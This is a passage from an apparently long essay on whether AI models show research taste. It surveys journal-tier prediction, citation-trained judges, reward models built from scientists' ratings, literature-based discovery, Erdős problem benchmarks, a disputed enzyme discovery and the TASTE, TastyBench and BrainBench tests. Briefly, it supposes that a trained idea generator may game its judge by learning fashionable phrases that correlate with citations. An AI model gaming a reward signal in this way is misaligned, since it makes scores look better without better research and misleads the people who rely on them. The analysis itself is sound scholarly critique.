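A model can also predict a journal's tier without judging ideas. In the psychology list, the third tier includes the *Journal of Happiness Studies*, and the fourth includes *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* and *Ecopsychology*. Two of the four journals in the top tier mainly publish reviews. A model could score well by learning that pitches about religion usually belong in the bottom tier and pitches for broad reviews in the top one, without learning which studies of religion are better. This may partly explain the 85.5 percent.

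The economics results fit this suspicion. The best model found 80 percent of the pitches from the bottom tier, which includes specialist journals such as *Agricultural Economics* and *Post-Soviet Affairs*. It found only 46 percent of those from the top tier, whose journals cover much the same topics as several in the tier just below.

Gong and colleagues argue against this kind of explanation. The untuned models had probably read a great deal about journal prestige, so if surface cues were enough, they should have done better than chance. But the untuned models could not have known which tier the researchers had assigned to the happiness journal, and fine-tuning would teach them that. When the team tried a prompt that named well-known journal lists, frontier models often guessed the kind of journal from a pitch's topic and style, so the team left that prompt out of the main comparison. The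 tuned models could have learned the same cues from their training examples. Training on some of a tier's journals and testing on the others would help show whether they did.

The pitches may also contain more information than a proposal would. They are meant to leave out methods and results, but both of the full examples the team published mention the study's design. One, about employees who work hard for the sake of their families, describes the contribution as revealing the "dark side" of family motivation, which is more or less the finding. Someone choosing among experiments wouldn't have that information. The editors had the extra detail too, so it doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it makes the test less like judging an idea in advance.

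Shortening the pitches to 40–60 words lowered GPT-4.1's score from 55.0 to 49.2 percent and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano's from 57.5 to 33.3 percent. The smaller model seems to have relied on wording and detail that the short pitches lacked. A good score on one format is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what makes an idea good.

### Learning from citations

Citations provide far more training examples than journal tiers do. Tong and colleagues trained a model, Scientific Judge, on their 720,341 pairs of papers from computer science, mathematics, physics and other fields. They call the method "reinforcement learning from community feedback" because the reward depends on how a research community treated the papers, not on ratings the developers paid for.

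The judge sees every pair of papers twice, with the order reversed the second time, and gets credit only if it chooses the right paper both times. Guessing at random would score 25 percent, and always picking the first paper would score zero. This is why one small model scored only 5.3 percent before training. It scored 61.9 percent afterwards, and much of that gain must come from learning to answer consistently.

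Training on citations raised the best judge, built on the modest open model Qwen3-30B, from 69.7 to 82.7 percent on 1,000 test pairs. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a leading general model without this training, scored 81.6 percent, a difference too small to mean much. It also did better than the judge on computer science. As with the management pairs, a strong model could rank papers well without being tuned for the task.

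According to Tong and colleagues, accuracy rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of training data. With logarithmic growth, doubling the data from 10,000 examples to 20,000 helps as much as doubling it from 360,000 to 720,000. A hundredfold lead in experience is fewer than seven doublings, so a model that has seen 100 times as many results as a scientist may have far less than 100 times her judgment.

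The judge's training carried over to several new settings:

| Test | Qwen3-30B before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2025, later than any in the training data | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention to papers | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| All fields, after training on computer science only | 69.7% | 76.4% |

The result for review scores is probably the most useful of these. Reviewers score a paper before it has collected most of its citations, so the judge seems to have learned something experts see in a paper early.

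Judgment transferred only partly between fields. Training on computer science papers alone raised accuracy in physics by 6.5 points, while training on all fields raised it by 16.8. The management models transferred less well. The best of them averaged 37.9 percent in the other seven social sciences, compared with 65.3 percent for models trained on the field being tested. The difference may again be due to boundaries, since training in one field can give a model a general sense of what researchers find interesting but not the cutoffs between sociology's tiers. Both results support Sourbut's view that most research taste is specific to a field.

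Tong and colleagues made some shortcuts harder to use. In one test, both papers in a pair were linked to the same faculty member, so a famous name or university couldn't distinguish them. In another, the papers were on very similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points in these tests.

The judge may still be predicting popularity. In one published example, it correctly picks a paper about an optimisation algorithm over one about generating training data. Its reasons include citation momentum and the expectation that optimisation methods will stay relevant for longer. A scientist choosing a topic might sensibly consider these too, but they concern what other researchers will want to read, and researchers can be enthusiastic about an idea that turns out to be wrong.

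These figures compare the judge with other language models, so they don't show how it compares with a scientist or a panel. Experienced physicists might score higher or lower than 82.7 percent on the physics pairs.

### Does reasoning help?

The two projects' findings on reinforcement learning differ. Gong and colleagues used it to train a model to reason its way to the right tier for each management pitch. The model got full reward for the correct tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one, provided its reasoning pointed to the tier it chose. It scored 40.3 percent, far below the 55 to 59 percent scored by models trained only to label pitches. GPT-5.5 also did no better with extended reasoning.

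The team's explanation is that people use knowledge they can't articulate when they judge ideas, so a model that has to give reasons loses some of it. That might be right, but the evidence comes from one reinforcement learning design in one field. The citation judge also writes out its reasoning, yet it improved a good deal. Reasoning may be more useful for comparing two papers than for locating an unwritten boundary.

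### From judging ideas to proposing them

A model that can judge ideas can also help train another model to propose them. Tong and colleagues call the second model a Scientific Thinker. It reads a recent paper and writes several ideas for follow-up work. The judge then compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If there are five ideas, one that beats three of the other four gets a reward of 0.75. Training makes the Scientific Thinker more likely to use the kind of thinking that produced the winning ideas.

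After training on 4,000 papers, the larger thinker's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5 percent of the time, but three other language models picked the winners. Training with an untuned judge produced a win rate of 73.0 percent, so learning from citations accounts for only 8.5 points of the result. For papers from after the training period, it accounts for 12.5 points.

Training raised the thinker's average win rate in comparisons with three strong general models from 30.3 percent to 54.2 percent. The trained thinker beat two of them and lost to Gemini 3 Pro.

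Nobody has carried out the proposed ideas, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. This is a more serious problem for the thinker than for the judge, because the judge's test papers have real citation counts, while an idea that exists only as a title and abstract has neither citations nor results. Training also pushes the thinker towards whatever the judge rewards, including any fashionable phrases that correlate with high citation counts. Three other language models could easily give high scores to the same phrases. Carrying out a random sample of the trained and untrained models' ideas would show whether the higher scores mean better research.

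### Learning from scientists' ratings

A third way to get lessons is to ask scientists directly. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the central puzzle from each of 121,640 recent preprints, mainly in biology and medicine, and asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses about it without seeing the authors' own. They then sent each author five of these hypotheses, and 6,749 scientists rated them for novelty, feasibility, the probability of being true and whether they would adopt them.

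Existing automated judges predicted the scientists' ratings poorly. Three language models' scores had a correlation of at most 0.35 with those ratings and clustered in the upper middle of the scale, much like the lenient grades in management.

Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model, which is a model that gives each idea a number for its quality. They turned the ratings into pairs in which the same scientist had preferred one idea to another. In the standard method for such data, the chance that a scientist prefers idea A to idea B depends on the difference between their scores, r:

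P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73 percent chance, and a difference of 2 to an 88 percent chance. The training also used a margin that grew with the gap between the scientist's two ratings. To avoid a penalty, the model had to put the scores of A and B further apart if she had rated A far above B than if she had rated A only slightly higher.

In biology, the trained model agreed with the scientist's preference on 69 percent of pairs for novelty, 67 percent for probability and 62 percent for feasibility. It did about as well in social science, except on novelty, where agreement fell to 64 percent. The best general-purpose reward model agreed on 49 to 55 percent of pairs, which is hardly better than guessing.

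Untuned models did surprisingly badly here, given that they had ranked management pitches correctly about three-quarters of the time. One likely reason is that each scientist's five ideas addressed the same puzzle, so a judge could not get far by noticing which topics were more fashionable. The scientists' ratings are also noisier than a journal's tier, because each reflects only one person's opinion. Still, laboratories choose between approaches to the same question when they pick their next experiment, and 62 to 69 percent may be a more realistic figure for that task than the 80 percent and above for citations.

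For a human comparison, Bao and colleagues looked at reviews of 26,731 conference submissions. When one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer agreed 61.0 percent of the time. The reward model exceeds this figure, but the tasks differ, since the reviewers assessed other people's finished papers and the scientists assessed short hypotheses about puzzles from their own work. A closer comparison would have a second specialist rate the same five hypotheses as the scientist and count how often the two agreed.

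The ratings reflect the scientists' biases as well as their expertise. Scientists rated ideas that resembled their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. When deciding whether to adopt an idea, they gave its likelihood of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty. A reward model trained on such ratings could easily learn to prefer familiar ideas. The scientists hadn't tested any of the hypotheses, so the model learned which ones they expected to be true.

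### A cultural technology or an independent learner

James Evans, who worked on this survey and on the earlier search for "alien" ideas, also wrote *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025) with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the statistician Cosma Shalizi. They argue that large models reorganise what people have made and are a new way to use information that others have accumulated, comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. They think it is a mistake to see the models mainly as intelligent agents.

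The price of wheat, for example, combines what thousands of farmers and millers know about the harvest, and a baker can plan better by looking at it. But it would be odd to call the price a better judge of wheat than any farmer.

A model tuned on journal tiers condenses thousands of editorial decisions into a judgment that a researcher can consult in a second. It also reproduces the gaps in the record. Bao and colleagues found that every language model they tested proposed fewer null hypotheses (claims that two things are unrelated) than human scientists did. They attribute this to the scarcity of null results in print. About three-quarters of the medicine and social science abstracts they analyzed from 2010 to 2025 contained no null claim.

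The opposing view is that a model can learn from the record and go beyond it. A model can certainly outdo the individuals who produced the record. If editors make their mistakes independently, a model that learns the majority's answer can be far more reliable than any one of them, just as a panel can. This may have happened in management.

A model trained on people's decisions also learns the mistakes they share. Suppose chemists wrongly believe that cheap metals never make good catalysts. A model trained on journal decisions will learn to mark down proposals that use them, but a model trained on thousands of measured yields can learn that some of them work. The strongest argument for an independent learner therefore applies to models trained on outcomes. AlphaGo Zero, for example, inherited no human opinions because it learned only from the results of its own games.

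Gong and colleagues cite the economist David Autor, who expected machines to acquire knowledge that people can't put into words by learning from outcomes instead of instructions. They see their results as consistent with this, although their models learned from editors' verdicts and not from experimental results.

The two views call for different baselines. If a model is a cultural technology, beating one unaided scientist is a low bar, as it would be for a good library. Better comparisons are other ways of drawing on the same knowledge, such as a panel of reviewers or a prediction market. Another useful test is whether a scientist chooses better with the model than with her colleagues' advice. On this view, the model's judgment comes from the field, so it can't be said to have beaten the field.

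If a model has learned from outcomes, its developers can reasonably compare it with any of the four baselines, including the field. They would need new experiments whose results neither the model nor the researchers had seen, and a forecast that represents the field's opinion.

Developers usually start with a model trained on human text and can then train it on experimental results. Even those results depend on people's choices, because a laboratory's logs cover only the experiments that someone thought worth running. If chemists had wrongly dismissed a cheap metal and never tried it, the measured yields would contain no data to correct the mistake, and the model or its users would have to run the experiment.

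## Joining results that no one person has read together

Chemists who have wrongly dismissed a cheap metal need a new experiment to discover their mistake. Other discoveries can begin without one, because one group has published half of an argument and another group has published the other half, but nobody has read both. A learner that has read everything could connect the two halves, which could give it an advantage even over the field as a whole.

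### Fish oil and cold fingers

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described a case of this in 1986. Raynaud's syndrome causes attacks, usually in the cold, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten and the skin turns white. Medical researchers had reported that people with the syndrome often have thick blood and platelets that clump easily. Other researchers, who studied diet and circulation, had reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. The two groups hardly cited each other, and Swanson found no article that connected their results. He suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

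In general terms, A (fish oil) affects B (the state of the blood), and B affects C (Raynaud's). One literature covers the first step and another covers the second, but no paper links A and C. Swanson called the missing conclusion "undiscovered public knowledge" because both halves had been published but nobody had put them together.

Such a conclusion is only a hypothesis. Thick blood might be a side effect of Raynaud's, or fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter. If each of the two steps has a 70 percent chance of being true in patients, and the chances are independent, there is a 49 percent chance that both are true. With four such steps, the chance that all are true is 24 percent.

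Doctors later tested the idea in 32 patients, who took either 12 capsules of fish oil a day or an olive-oil placebo (*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, 1989). Fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's alone, but not in those whose Raynaud's came with another disease. The trial was small, so it gives Swanson's suggestion modest support.

Swanson's reasoning can also guide a search. A researcher can start from a disease, list the bodily changes that go with it, and look up what affects each change. With 20 changes and 30 substances for each, she has 600 candidates instead of every substance in medicine. Sourati and Evans later built related models to predict discoveries from where scientists work.

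### Reading everything without combining it

The researchers in a field can collectively read all of its papers and still miss most of the possible connections between them. Suppose a field has 100,000 papers, divided equally among 50 specialties, and each specialty has 20 researchers who read all 2,000 of its papers and nothing else. Every paper then has 20 readers, but the papers form about 5 billion pairs, and for 98 percent of those pairs, nobody has read both papers.

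Real researchers do read outside their specialties. If each of the 1,000 also mastered a second specialty, and no two had the same combination, they would cover about 82 percent of the pairs. But that would double everyone's reading, and people tend to choose a neighbouring specialty over a distant one.

A model trained on all 100,000 papers has been trained on both halves of every pair. Its training covers no more papers than the field has read, but in the first example it has 50 times as many pairs available. Most of those pairs are worthless, and the model may never connect two facts that both appeared in its training data.

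### Patel's question

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has asked several AI researchers why language models, which had memorised a large part of everything people have written, didn't seem to have made discoveries by connecting facts from different sources. He would expect a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much to find new treatments all the time, by noticing that one paper describes a cause of some symptom and another describes a drug that acts on that cause.

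The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people don't do this either. They can know two facts without noticing that they belong together, and nobody sees all the consequences of what they know. Most English speakers use the word "breakfast" for years before they notice that it means breaking a fast. On this view, Patel's imaginary person would also miss connections that Patel expects. The reply is hard to test because no human has ever memorised that much, but Swanson's case supports it, since some doctors must have known about both Raynaud's and fish oil without connecting them.

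A model's design makes the problem worse. In the forum thread *kavya's Shortform*, commenter J Bostock explains that a model may store "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" as separate facts in its parameters. It can combine them only if something causes it to use both on the same piece of text. Even then, it doesn't store the conclusion that A leads to C, so it has to work it out again next time. Training doesn't add the missing link, because it rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, and nobody wrote that A leads to C.

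The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), accepts that people usually miss connections but thinks their minds keep looking for them. We have all had an idea in the shower that joins two things we weren't consciously thinking about. Gwern suggests that the brain tries a great many unlikely pairings in the background, perhaps using the regions that become active when we daydream, and that we notice only the rare ones that work. A chatbot has no such background process, so it stops once it has answered the question it was given.

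Gwern's proposed remedy is a program that would retrieve two facts at random, ask the model whether anything interesting connects them, and save the good answers as new facts for later rounds. Most of this computing would be wasted, and few customers would pay twenty times as much for a chatbot that occasionally produced an original idea. Gwern therefore expects developers to run the expensive search themselves and train cheaper models on the results.

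### Sorting the pairs

Sean Goedecke, a software developer, had been trying to build something similar. He gave models including o3 and GPT-4.1 two ideas and asked what connected them. The results were poor because a model can always find some connection between two ideas if a user asks for one.

Even a program that found every real connection would need a way to tell them apart from the worthless pairs. Suppose one pair in a million contains something valuable. The 5 billion pairs from the earlier example would then contain 5,000 valuable connections. At one cent per pair, examining them all would cost $50 million, or $10,000 per valuable connection, which many funders would consider cheap. But if the program wrongly approved 1 percent of the worthless pairs, it would produce 50 million false leads along with the 5,000 real ones, and a laboratory would have to test about 10,000 leads for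 each success.

A model gains little from its large memory unless it also has good research taste. A model that wrongly approved only one in a million worthless pairs of results would produce about as many real leads as false ones, and its advantage over the field could be very large. The accuracy figures for editors, scientists and tuned models judging ideas are all far below that level.

The sorting is easier for someone who already has a question in mind. In the same forum discussion, kavya says that the ideas people turn over in the background are tied to questions they already care about. Someone who has worried about Raynaud's for ten years will notice a remark about blood viscosity that other readers of the same diet article skip.

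### Ten solutions that already existed

Mathematics is a good place to look for an answer to Patel's question, because it has many precisely stated open questions and proofs need no laboratory. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began cataloguing them on a website, which by September 2026 listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved.

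In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about that already solved the problems. When Bloom marks a problem as open, he means that he hasn't seen a solution, so one may have been published decades ago. Weil deleted the post. In *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2025) concluded that the model had merely repeated answers from the internet.

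Probably few people know the literature on these problems better than Bloom, and GPT-5 found ten solutions that he had missed. This is a success when measured against one expert's knowledge, but not against the field's, because mathematicians had already solved all ten problems. GPT-5 also didn't join any results together, since each solution was complete and it only had to match it to the problem.

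The episode does show how low the transmission rate can be, since ten published solutions had not reached the person who was collecting them. People were already finding such solutions before GPT-5. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and some of those solutions were years old.

### Half of the answer since 1936

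Later results involved more than finding a paper. In 1980, Erdős and Ronald Graham posed problem 281, a question in number theory. Neel Somani solved it with the help of GPT-5.2 Pro, and the mathematician Terence Tao called this perhaps the clearest case yet of an AI solving an open mathematical problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

Shortly afterwards, a contributor using the name KoishiChan found a much shorter solution. A little-known theorem by Rogers immediately reduces the problem to a result that Erdős had published with Harold Davenport in 1936. Erdős had therefore known one of the two results for 44 years when he posed the question, but had apparently never come across the other. Nobody had noticed that the two results together solved the problem, which is the pattern Swanson described.

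GPT-5.2 Pro also missed it and used a different argument. Rogers's theorem doesn't seem to be available online, so it probably wasn't in the model's training data. A model can combine only what its developers have collected, and some of a field's knowledge is in old books or in the memory of a few specialists.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* describes a result closer to what Patel had in mind. GPT-5.4 Pro spent about 80 minutes on problem 1196 and produced a solution. Tao wrote that the work revealed a previously undescribed connection between the study of how whole numbers break down into primes and the theory of Markov processes, in which each random step depends only on the current position. He thought the connection could matter well beyond the problem.

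Models can therefore make some of the connections that Patel found missing. But someone had given the model a problem that linked the two areas. The same is true of most successes in other sciences. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) collects case studies from physics, biology and other fields in which the model contributed new steps to research scientists already had under way, and describes where human input was still essential. These results fit the replies to Patel better than his expectation, because a large memory produced little until somebody supplied a question and paid for the search.

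### Why a problem stays open

An open problem is an imperfect test against the field baseline. No one in the field has solved it, but that may be because hardly anyone has tried rather than because it is hard.

If each serious attempt has a chance q of succeeding, the chance that a problem is still open after k attempts is

(1 − q)ᵏ

An easy problem (q = 0.2) that two people have tried has a 64 percent chance of still being open. A hard problem (q = 0.02) that 30 people have tried has a 55 percent chance. Both appear on the same list of open problems, though the easy one would almost certainly have been solved if 30 people had worked on it. A model that solves the easy one has done something the field hadn't, but any competent mathematician might have solved it with a free week.

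Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes the Erdős problems as ranging from minor curiosities to central questions in number theory and other areas. Bloom hoped from the start that modern techniques would clear away the obscure ones and leave a core of difficult, interesting problems.

Unreported failures also make AI look more successful than it is. Tao has warned that successes go viral while failed attempts rarely get published. The Decoder reports a success rate of 1 to 2 percent in a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems. At 1.5 percent, a model that tried 650 problems would solve about ten, and the public would hear mainly about those ten.

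### Sixty-eight chosen problems

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to address both difficulties in a new benchmark. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. He included only problems whose solution, if a human had produced it, would deserve publication in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard before August 2026.

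Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, a large part of the field's written knowledge. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This makes errors very unlikely but adds a lot of work. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines to express in Lean.

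Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the first results on September 1. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch also gave Astra further attempts outside the benchmark's rules, many with larger budgets, which raised its total to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
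|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total. The cheapest successful attempt on each of the five solved problems adds up to about $1,600, less than 1 percent of the total. Nearly all the money went on problems Astra couldn't solve, so a mathematician who could predict which ones it could would have been very useful. The benchmark doesn't test that ability, which is a form of research taste.

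Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which keeps a running list, counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29. Many were solved at once that month, when OpenAI released more than 700 proofs. The list includes solutions by any method, and AI companies have disclosed little about how they get such results, so 17 out of 68 isn't comparable with Astra's two. Still, a quarter of the problems on a list chosen for its difficulty were solved in less than three months.

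Bloom had deliberately left out the obscure problems, so neglect is a less convincing explanation for these results than for the earlier ones. On these problems, the solvers have done better than the field had.

But the models didn't choose these problems. Erdős posed or studied them, and Bloom picked out the ones that mattered. Solving a problem is no evidence of taste in choosing one, since a student who solves every problem her supervisor gives her may still be bad at finding her own. The computer check doesn't provide that evidence either. SiliconANGLE (2026), writing about ten earlier results from Astra, notes that Lean can confirm a proof but that a mathematician still has to judge whether the result matters.

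A small change would make the benchmark test one part of taste. In August, the organisers could have asked models and mathematicians to name the 17 problems they expected to be solved first. Someone guessing at random would have got four right. If a model had got ten right, the best mathematician six and a panel eight, the model would have shown better judgment than either about which problems were ready to be solved, though it would take longer to learn which solutions were worth having.

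### Who found the enzyme?

A dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to establish what a field already knew. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from its new molecular biology laboratory, an enzyme system. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

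The search resembled Gwern's expensive background process. About 950 copies of Claude searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, or nearly 20,000 hours of work if they all ran throughout. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that they found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One copy noticed a string of short DNA repeats beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement looks like CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that other researchers had already identified the enzyme, and Anthropic claimed that Claude seemed to be the first to recognise the wider system around it.

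The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said his team had made the discovery first and had been sharing its research with Claude. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says that he found the enzymes in 2022, that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago, and that he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to them.

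If Mestre's suspicion is right, Claude repeated one group's unpublished finding, and the case is weaker than GPT-5's ten solutions, which at least came from published papers. If Anthropic is right, Claude independently found in 21 hours something that a specialist team had been studying for four years, which would be impressive against any single researcher. But if Mestre's dates are correct, the field already had the finding in either case, because a field's knowledge includes a good deal that is missing from the published record.

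Anthropic could test the suspicion by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded his drafts. If that model also picked out the system, the drafts could not have been the reason. If it failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because an older model might be less capable.

Some biologists object to the word "discovery" regardless of who came first. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, quotes one biologist as arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the argument. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, was more positive and said in remarks released by Anthropic that the repeats deserved further study.

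The choice of leads bears most directly on taste. Anthropic says the agents decided for themselves which leads to pursue, so they narrowed 200,000 genes to 20. Whether they chose well depends on what the system does, which nobody yet knows, and on what they passed over in the other 199,980.

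## How test results change with the human comparator

A test organiser could score Anthropic's agents on their choice of 20 genes by asking biologists to judge it or by waiting until laboratories have worked out what the genes do. The answer key limits which humans a model can beat, and the same score can be a win against some humans and a loss against others.

### When the answer key contains a mistake

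Suppose a field has a settled opinion on four pairs of research ideas, and experiments later show that it was wrong about the last pair.

| Pair | Field's verdict | Experimental result | Scientist's choice | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | A | B |
| 3 | A | A | A | A |
| 4 | A | B | A | B |

If the experimental results are the answer key, the model scores four out of four, the field three and the scientist two. If the field's verdicts are the key, the field scores four, and the model and the scientist tie at three. The scores change because the field was wrong about the fourth pair. Under the field's verdicts, the model loses a point for its correct answer on that pair, and the scientist gains one for making the same mistake as the field.

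For the same reason, the fine-tuned models' lead over the panel of 48 editors was only a lead at predicting the field's decisions.

A verdict-scored result does put some limits on how often a model is right about the world. Let a be the share of pairs on which the model agrees with the key, and f the share on which the key agrees with reality. With two options per pair, the model's real accuracy lies between

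|a + f − 1| and 1 − |a − f|

In the example, the scientist and the model each agree with the field on 75 percent of the pairs, and the field is right on 75 percent of them. The formula then allows a real accuracy anywhere from 50 to 100 percent, and the scientist and the model are at opposite ends of that range. Telling them apart would take experiments to find out where the answer key is wrong.

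### TASTE: one researcher's preference as the key

*TASTE*, the test of judgment about AI safety proposals, is verdict-scored, and models haven't yet matched single researchers on it. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety and assigned four to each question. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements with one partner and then revised their scores. The two pairs on each question didn't talk to each other.

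The finished test has 92 pairs of proposals, and the correct answer for each pair is the proposal one researcher preferred. To estimate how well a human would do, Baig and colleagues used scores from people who hadn't discussed the proposals with that researcher. If Anna's preference is the correct answer, for example, the estimate might take Carla's score for the first proposal and Dev's for the second, and count a match if the higher score went to the proposal Anna preferred. The scores often had to come from two people because the proposals in a pair could come from different questions, and there wasn't always another person who had rated both.

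These stand-ins matched the key 77 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues also report a more common measure, which counts only researchers who scored both proposals themselves. It gives 83 percent but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 percent, and nearly all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, but the best model still scored lower than a single researcher.

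Much of the gap seems to come from the models' tendency to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. With the questions visible, Fable 5 got 69 percent when the two proposals answered different questions, compared with the researchers' 76 percent. When both proposals answered the same question, it got 31 percent and the researchers got 82 percent. Hiding the question raised Fable 5's score on these same-question pairs to 47 percent. There were only 18 such pairs, so the figures are imprecise, but they suggest that the model's problem is partly that it follows the wrong instruction.

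### How much of the key is collective

A single researcher sets each answer in *TASTE*, but only after hearing a colleague's objections. The colleague may have pointed out a paper she didn't know or a sentence she had misread. According to an AI classification of the recorded discussions, misreading caused 17 percent of the disagreements and missing knowledge of earlier work caused 9 percent. Different expectations about what would work in practice caused 23 percent, and those are harder to settle in conversation.

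Before the discussions, researchers' preferences agreed with those of held-out colleagues 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent when Baig and colleagues used the revised scores and kept only judgments marked as strongly confident. With only one of these steps, agreement was lower, at 49 percent for all the revised scores and 59 percent for the strongly confident scores from before the discussions.

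Averaging scores didn't have the same effect as discussion. When Baig and colleagues averaged each strongly confident pre-discussion score with the partner's score, agreement was 57 percent. The discussion apparently added information that wasn't in either person's score. But each comparison involves only 44 to 70 preferences, so the difference could be partly chance.

The test keeps only confident judgments with a wide gap in scores, so the 77 percent describes performance on unusually clear cases. On unfiltered proposals, a second researcher would predict the first one's preferences much less well, and a model might too.

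The answer key is also far from a whole field's opinion. One researcher supplied the answers to 38 of the 92 pairs. For 16 pairs, the held-out researchers mostly preferred the other proposal. A model would lose those points for siding with two experienced people against one. Nobody has scored a larger panel against this key, so the test gives a result only for the individual baseline.

The comparison with individuals isn't quite even either. In the main test, the models had instructions to predict a particular researcher's taste and set aside their own. The human stand-ins gave their own opinions, which still matched the researcher's taste better than the models' predictions did.

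### A test that no human has taken

*TastyBench* has no human result. It takes 38 papers from early 2024 about improving language models through reinforcement learning and ranks them by how quickly they gained citations. Models then compared the papers' core ideas in pairs, and their choices were used to build a second ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally poor at matching the citation ranking.

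The test's makers concluded that frontier models didn't have superhuman research taste. As a rough lower bound for a superhuman score, they used 0.525, which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods. But people given only the short summaries might have done just as badly as the models. If the best researcher in the field had scored 0.1, a model that scored 0.2 would have been superhuman on this test and still poor at the task. The makers acknowledge that the lack of a human baseline is a major weakness.

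### BrainBench: models against neuroscientists one at a time

The best-known outcome-scored test for scientific results is BrainBench, which Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) describe in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* had published in 2023 and made a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. For example, activity in a brain region might increase in one version and decrease in the other. The test-taker had to pick the real abstract.

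The models didn't have to write an answer. Luo and colleagues measured how surprising each version was to the model, using a quantity called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th word fragment based on the text before it. If the model assigned every fragment a probability of 50 percent, the perplexity would be 2, and at 40 percent it would be 2.5. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

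The human participants were 171 people with an average of ten years' experience in neuroscience, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff. Working alone, each judged nine abstracts, six of them from a set of 200 that experts had prepared, so about five people judged each of those 200. On average the humans were right 63.4 percent of the time and the 15 models 81.4 percent. When Luo and colleagues counted only the answers in the top fifth for self-reported expertise, human accuracy rose to 66.2 percent.

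The models therefore clearly beat individual neuroscientists. The test can't provide a baseline for the best individual because nine questions are too few to identify that person. Someone who is right 63.4 percent of the time has about a 10 percent chance of getting at least eight out of nine, so if all 171 were that accurate, around 17 would score that high by luck.

### What a neuroscience panel might have scored

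Luo and colleagues give no score for the five or so people on each abstract pooled together. But the individual average does limit what a panel of that size could achieve. If five people judge an abstract independently and each has the same chance p of being right, their majority is right with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

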